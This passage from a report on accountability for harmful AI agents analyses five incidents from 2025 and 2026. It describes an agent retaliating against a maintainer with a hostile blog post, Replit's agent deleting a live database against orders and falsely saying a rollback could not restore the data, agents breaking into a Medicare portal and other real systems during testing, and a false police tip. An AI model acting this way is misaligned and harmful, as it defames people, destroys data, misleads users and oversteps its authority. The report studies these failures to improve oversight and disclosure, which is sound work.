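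## Case reports: where the chain held and where it broke

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what happens after an agent harms somebody outside the company, which testing Harbour Foods' records with fifty routine orders would not show. In one, the agent's target had no way to find out who was running it. In the other four, an identifiable person or organisation was behind the agent, and the difficulties had more to do with noticing the harm, telling the people affected and putting things right.

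### An agent with no known operator

In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project wants a human contributor who understands the change. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's earlier work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and several later posts.

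Anyone could see which agent had done it, because the same account had offered the code and linked to the attack. But the account didn't show who ran the agent. The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines, so no vendor had a customer record or could turn the agent off. GitHub could have suspended the account, but the operator could have opened another.

About a week later, someone anonymously came forward as the operator. This person said the agent had its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but had given the agent standing instructions that encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it became inactive on GitHub.

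Shambaugh therefore got an explanation, which is part of what Bovens means by accountability, but nobody could impose much of a consequence on an anonymous operator. The explanation was also hard to check, because someone who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to tell the same story, and each model provider would have had logs of only part of the agent's work.

The operator had followed half of NIST's advice. The agent had its own accounts, but nothing linked them to whoever ran it. If the agent had used its operator's personal GitHub account, Shambaugh might have known whom to ask within minutes. For principal attribution, giving an agent a separate identity that can't be traced to anyone can be worse than letting it use its operator's.

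### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

This is the clearest of the five cases of quick attribution. One user was working with one agent in one project, and their conversation contained both the instruction and the agent's admission that it had ignored the instruction. Lemkin published parts of the exchange. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund.

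The conversation log helped, but so did the very short chain. Lemkin didn't have to rule out a second agent, a shared login or another company, so the case is only weak evidence that good logs would make a long chain quick to trace. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked.

Lemkin's instruction had the same weakness as the buyer's €5,000 ceiling, since the workspace still allowed what the instruction forbade. The agent was acting on Lemkin's authority, so a trace that ended with him would have been correct, but it would have missed Replit. As the vendor, Replit was best placed to prevent a repeat because only it could change the workspace for every customer. Masad announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

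### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, didn't learn of this for almost three months.

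The documents, together with press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), make it possible to see where the time went:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
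| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

Some accounts give 84 days between the breach and the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

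OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach. It found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The records of the June run evidently already existed, but nobody had looked at them closely enough to notice that the agent had broken into a government server.

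The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew which agent was responsible and that the agent was its own. Bot Mutiny reports that the company says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach.

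The portal still had the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. That made waiting for a full account harder to justify than if the only question had been what happened in June. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, so for at least a month OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the agency responsible for the server didn't know about.

The last delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. The email waited almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A direct call to the agency's head of cybersecurity would probably have saved most of the 36 hours, though not the time needed to check the claim.

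OpenAI eventually answered for the agent. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. The company also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The headline of Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, refers to Altman's absence.

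In Bovens's terms, the inquiry gave OpenAI a forum to answer to, but the consequences are less settled. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and its direct implications minor. He did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The government responded mainly by planning new rules, including a duty to report such incidents quickly.

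The claim that the agent reached no patient records comes from OpenAI's own review, which found "no evidence" that it had. Albanese called the harm minor, which is consistent with that finding, but OpenAI had an interest in the result of its review. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence, which is more useful than its assurance alone because the agency can compare the evidence with its own server logs.

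### A tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the agent filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case.

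Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, almost as long as Services Australia had waited. The tip had been marked as spam, which probably limited the harm. That also gave the police little reason to look for the sender. The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

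Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after the company notified the police. It groups incidents into four categories, one of which is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified each government agency involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons, but the omission means outsiders need the affected parties' accounts to check the company's description of the harm.

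The agent's authority is also harder to judge for the tip than for the Medicare breach. Research into medical spending clearly doesn't include breaking into a server. But an agent told to invent tasks for a web page and perform them will sometimes come across a page whose main purpose is to collect forms. If its instructions don't mention submitting forms, an investigator can trace the tip to Anthropic and still be unable to say whether the agent exceeded its authority. For order 1182, an investigator could at least compare the amount with a €5,000 limit.

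The police would find it hard to identify senders more reliably here. They have good reasons to accept anonymous tips, and a form that required proof of identity would deter some people from sending them. The operator can much more easily prevent the problem by keeping the agent away from real forms, or discover it by checking what the agent has sent.

### When the tester isn't the developer

In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

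Two organisations shaped what the agent could do. AISI ran the exercise and deliberately gave the agent internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic developed the model, and the safeguards it adds to its general releases were switched off. Under the definitions used for Harbour Foods, AISI was the principal, because the agent was working on its authority. But AISI couldn't fully explain why the model behaved as it did, and Anthropic wasn't responsible for AISI's decision to connect the exercise to the internet.

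AISI and Anthropic responded sensibly. AISI published an incident report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default. In October Anthropic published its assessment of the model's behaviour alongside an independent report. The records were detailed enough to separate the nine runs from the other 34, and Anthropic examined one main transcript and then the remaining eight. They identified causes better than most of the automated methods tested on Who&When could, although the work was easier here because each run was a separate attempt at a known task.

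In four further incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises that another of Anthropic's testing partners had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the two organisations had misunderstood each other.

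In the AISI case, an investigator could ask who had decided to allow internet access and why, but nobody seems to have made that decision in the other partner's case, so there was no delegation to look up. The same thing could happen if a vendor set up Harbour Foods' purchasing workspace and each side assumed the other had blocked access to the bank account. A written list of connections, with a person from each company responsible for checking them before the agent starts, would be an easy precaution.

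### The five incidents compared

| | matplotlib | Replit | Medicare | Philadelphia | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | MJ Rathbun, apparently on OpenClaw | Replit's coding agent | Internal OpenAI agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Role | Code contributor | App developer | Researcher on medical spending | Inventor and tester of web tasks | Attacker in a security exercise |
| Workspace | Isolated machine with its own accounts | Project with access to a live database | Internal training and evaluation | Test with access to live websites | Simulated network with internet access |
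| On whose authority | An anonymous operator | Lemkin | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| Who found out | Shambaugh | Lemkin | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| Time taken | About a week until the operator came forward, still unnamed | Agent known at once; vendor responded within days | Up to 54 days to detect, 83 to notify | 81 days to notify | Public report on 4 August 2026 |
| Who answered | The operator, anonymously | Masad, for Replit | Kwon, for OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI for the test, Anthropic for the model |

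Only the matplotlib case was a failure to identify the principal. OpenAI and Anthropic could connect their agents' actions to themselves once they had found the right transcripts. But Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned who was responsible because the companies told them, not by tracing the actions themselves. If the companies hadn't reviewed their records and disclosed what they found, the incidents might have looked from outside like the work of an unknown intruder or a dishonest tipster, assuming anyone noticed them at all.

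The two long delays also occurred at companies with very extensive records. Shambaugh and Lemkin knew about the harm quickly because Shambaugh was its target and Lemkin was using the agent at the time. In Canberra and Philadelphia, the people affected could not see the harm, so nobody could start tracing it to a responsible person until the operator found it in its own logs.

These failures call for different repairs. A credential that bound MJ Rathbun to a person would have given Shambaugh somebody to approach, but a similar credential on OpenAI's agent wouldn't have made OpenAI read the June transcript sooner. Services Australia would have had to notice the break-in before it could use the credential to identify the agent. OpenAI lacked monitoring during the run and a rule about how soon to warn the owner of an affected system. Even with a complete chain from order 1182 to Ana, Harbour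 Foods could leave a supplier waiting for months unless somebody has the job of contacting suppliers when an agent makes a mistake.

A known principal doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Replit's user got his data back and was promised changes to the product. The apology and parliamentary hearing have some value for Australia, but they couldn't undo the three months when the agency didn't know about the flaw. There are only five incidents here, chosen because they are well documented, so it would be rash to conclude that late notification is generally a bigger problem than missing identities.

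### Which incidents become public

Successful traces are rarely published. If Harbour Foods' buyer orders the same oil twice, and Ana finds the responsible instance and cancels the duplicate in ten minutes, neither she nor the supplier has much reason to write about it. Public cases are therefore likely to make accountability chains look worse than they are. Lemkin and Shambaugh also described their experiences to large audiences, which most people with a complaint about an agent don't have.

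Public incidents are also biased in the other direction. The worst failures, where nobody notices the harm or nobody can connect it to an agent, may never become public as AI incidents. Services Australia came close to being an example. The net effect of the two biases can't be calculated, so the share of public incidents with an unknown principal is very weak evidence of the share among all incidents.

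The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. OpenAI introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems in September, when it disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Two that it rated "critical" had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. The cluster in May and June could mean that its agents behaved worse then, or only that the company searched those months more thoroughly. A better reporting process should also increase the count even if the agents don't change.

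Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search in unusual detail. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

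Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (roughly 2%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about serious break-ins, but Claude did not review anything the first scan missed, and it is from the same model family as the agents under review.

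Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful incident rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the agent could reach a real system, and all four incidents came from exercises built by one partner. The count also depends on the severity threshold. Anthropic considered the incidents it reported in October, including the false tip, much less serious than the four break-ins, but a police department dealing with a murdered person's family might set the threshold differently.

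Three of the five incidents in the table happened while an AI developer or a government institute was training or testing a model, and in at least two of those the agent ran without its usual safeguards. These organisations keep transcripts of what their agents do and are under public pressure to disclose problems. A wholesaler lacks both the records and the pressure, so the cases are a better guide to testing at large developers than to agents that make purchases for a wholesaler.

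Aviation has a partial solution to this kind of bias. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation, including reports of mistakes that were caught in time. A similar scheme for companies that use agents would be most informative if it also accepted reports of caught mistakes, such as the duplicate order Ana cancelled after ten minutes, with a note of which records led her to the right instance.
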